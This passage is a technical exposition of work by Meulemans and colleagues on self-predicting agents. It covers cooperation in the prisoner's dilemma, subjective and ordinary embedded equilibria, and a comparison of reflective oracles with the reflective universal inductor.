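A defender of causal decision theory would object that the copy makes its own choice, and that defecting earns 1 point more whatever the copy chooses. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning is right for an agent outside the system it models, but that an agent inside the system cannot intervene from outside, and predicts less accurately if it ignores what its own choice reveals. Two copies that take this evidence into account earn more than two agents that follow causal decision theory. But an agent that cooperates because it is 60% sure of facing a copy loses a point whenever its opponent is unrelated.

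Cooperation does not require a self-model either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that does not know the rules of the game and gives probability α to an environment in which the opponent's move instantly copies the agent's. If α is large enough, this agent also comes to cooperate, because it wrongly believes that its choice causes the opponent's.

### Embedded equilibria

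Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player could gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium to describe the outcomes that self-predicting agents reach. Wolfgang Spohn's work on dependency equilibria partly inspired these definitions.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to their own beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs give the correct probability to everything that actually happens. In a known repeated game, players whose beliefs have a grain of truth eventually play an ε-version of this equilibrium, in which their beliefs are within ε of the truth.

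Even if a player's beliefs about what happens are correct, they don't determine what would happen if it took an action it never takes. An *embedded equilibrium* specifies this with a *dependency distribution*, a distribution over universes that all the players accept. Players use it to evaluate actions that have probability zero in the equilibrium.

Suppose both players always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If the dependency distribution allows only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the players are independent under the distribution, defecting is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In a repeated game, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable dependency distribution. When all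 the players share the same joint mixture, their play approaches an ε-embedded equilibrium.

In a correlated equilibrium, a driver who considers running a red light assumes that the other drivers will still obey their lights, whereas in an embedded equilibrium, a player who considers deviating may expect similar players to deviate too.

The subjective version permits almost any behavior in an unknown game because it depends so much on beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. The cause is the same as with dogmatic priors, but a self-predicting agent can also fall into this trap by taking its own deviation as evidence that it has been in a bad universe all along.

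### The reflective universal inductor

All these convergence results assume a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues therefore look for a class of universes that includes every computable universe and every universe in which their agents, with beliefs over that same class, interact in a computable environment. They find two such classes, one using an ordinary reflective oracle and the other using their own alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*.

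The inductor is a mixture of machines that each write out a whole history, bit by bit, with the actions and percepts in code:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M(h)$$

Here $\lambda_M(h)$ is the probability that machine $M$ writes a history beginning with $h$. The machines can query an oracle about $\rho$ itself, to find out whether $\rho(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$ for a given bit $b$, history $h$ and threshold $p$. The oracle follows the same rules as a reflective oracle. The definition is circular again, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every suitable choice of weights, though there may be more than one.

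The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat machines that can run forever without producing output. For the earlier machine $G$, which runs forever with probability 0.3, a reflective oracle may set the probability of a 1 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. With the reflective universal inductor, that probability stays at 0.5 and the missing 0.3 goes to neither bit. A machine that never writes anything stops contributing to the inductor's predictions after the first bit, whereas a reflective oracle would give it arbitrary predictions. The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method here. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends, along with the agent.

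Without completion, a machine must set a limit $N$ on its queries before each bit. Suppose a machine without this limit repeats one query until the answer is 1 and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability one in a million, the machine eventually outputs 1 with probability 1. If the oracle never answers 1, the machine never outputs anything. An arbitrarily small change in the oracle can therefore change the output probability from 1 to 0, and fixed-point proofs do not work with such jumps. A reflective oracle avoids the problem because it can assign any output probability to a machine that never outputs anything. With a limit of $N$ queries, the output probability instead falls smoothly to zero as the oracle's probability of answering 1 does.

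| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | the output of any machine | the forecast of one mixture |
| Missing probability | the oracle assigns it to outputs | it is left out |
| Queries per bit | unlimited | limited in advance |
| Prior weights | agents can have different ones | all agents share the same ones |
| Planning | optimal over an unlimited future | approximate, over a finite horizon |

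With a reflective oracle, agents that plan over an unlimited future belong to their own class of universes. When several of them interact, even in an unknown game, they converge to a version of the ε-subjective embedded equilibrium that allows for each agent having seen different things. With the inductor, exact planning could require infinitely many queries, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate a small error. If the horizon grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, these agents also have a grain of truth and converge to nearly the same kind of equilibrium.

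Both approaches still require all the agents to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as a form of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers make the agents' predictions of one another consistent before they meet. The inductor also requires every agent that uses it to start from one particular set of prior weights, because its oracle answers questions about a mixture with those weights.
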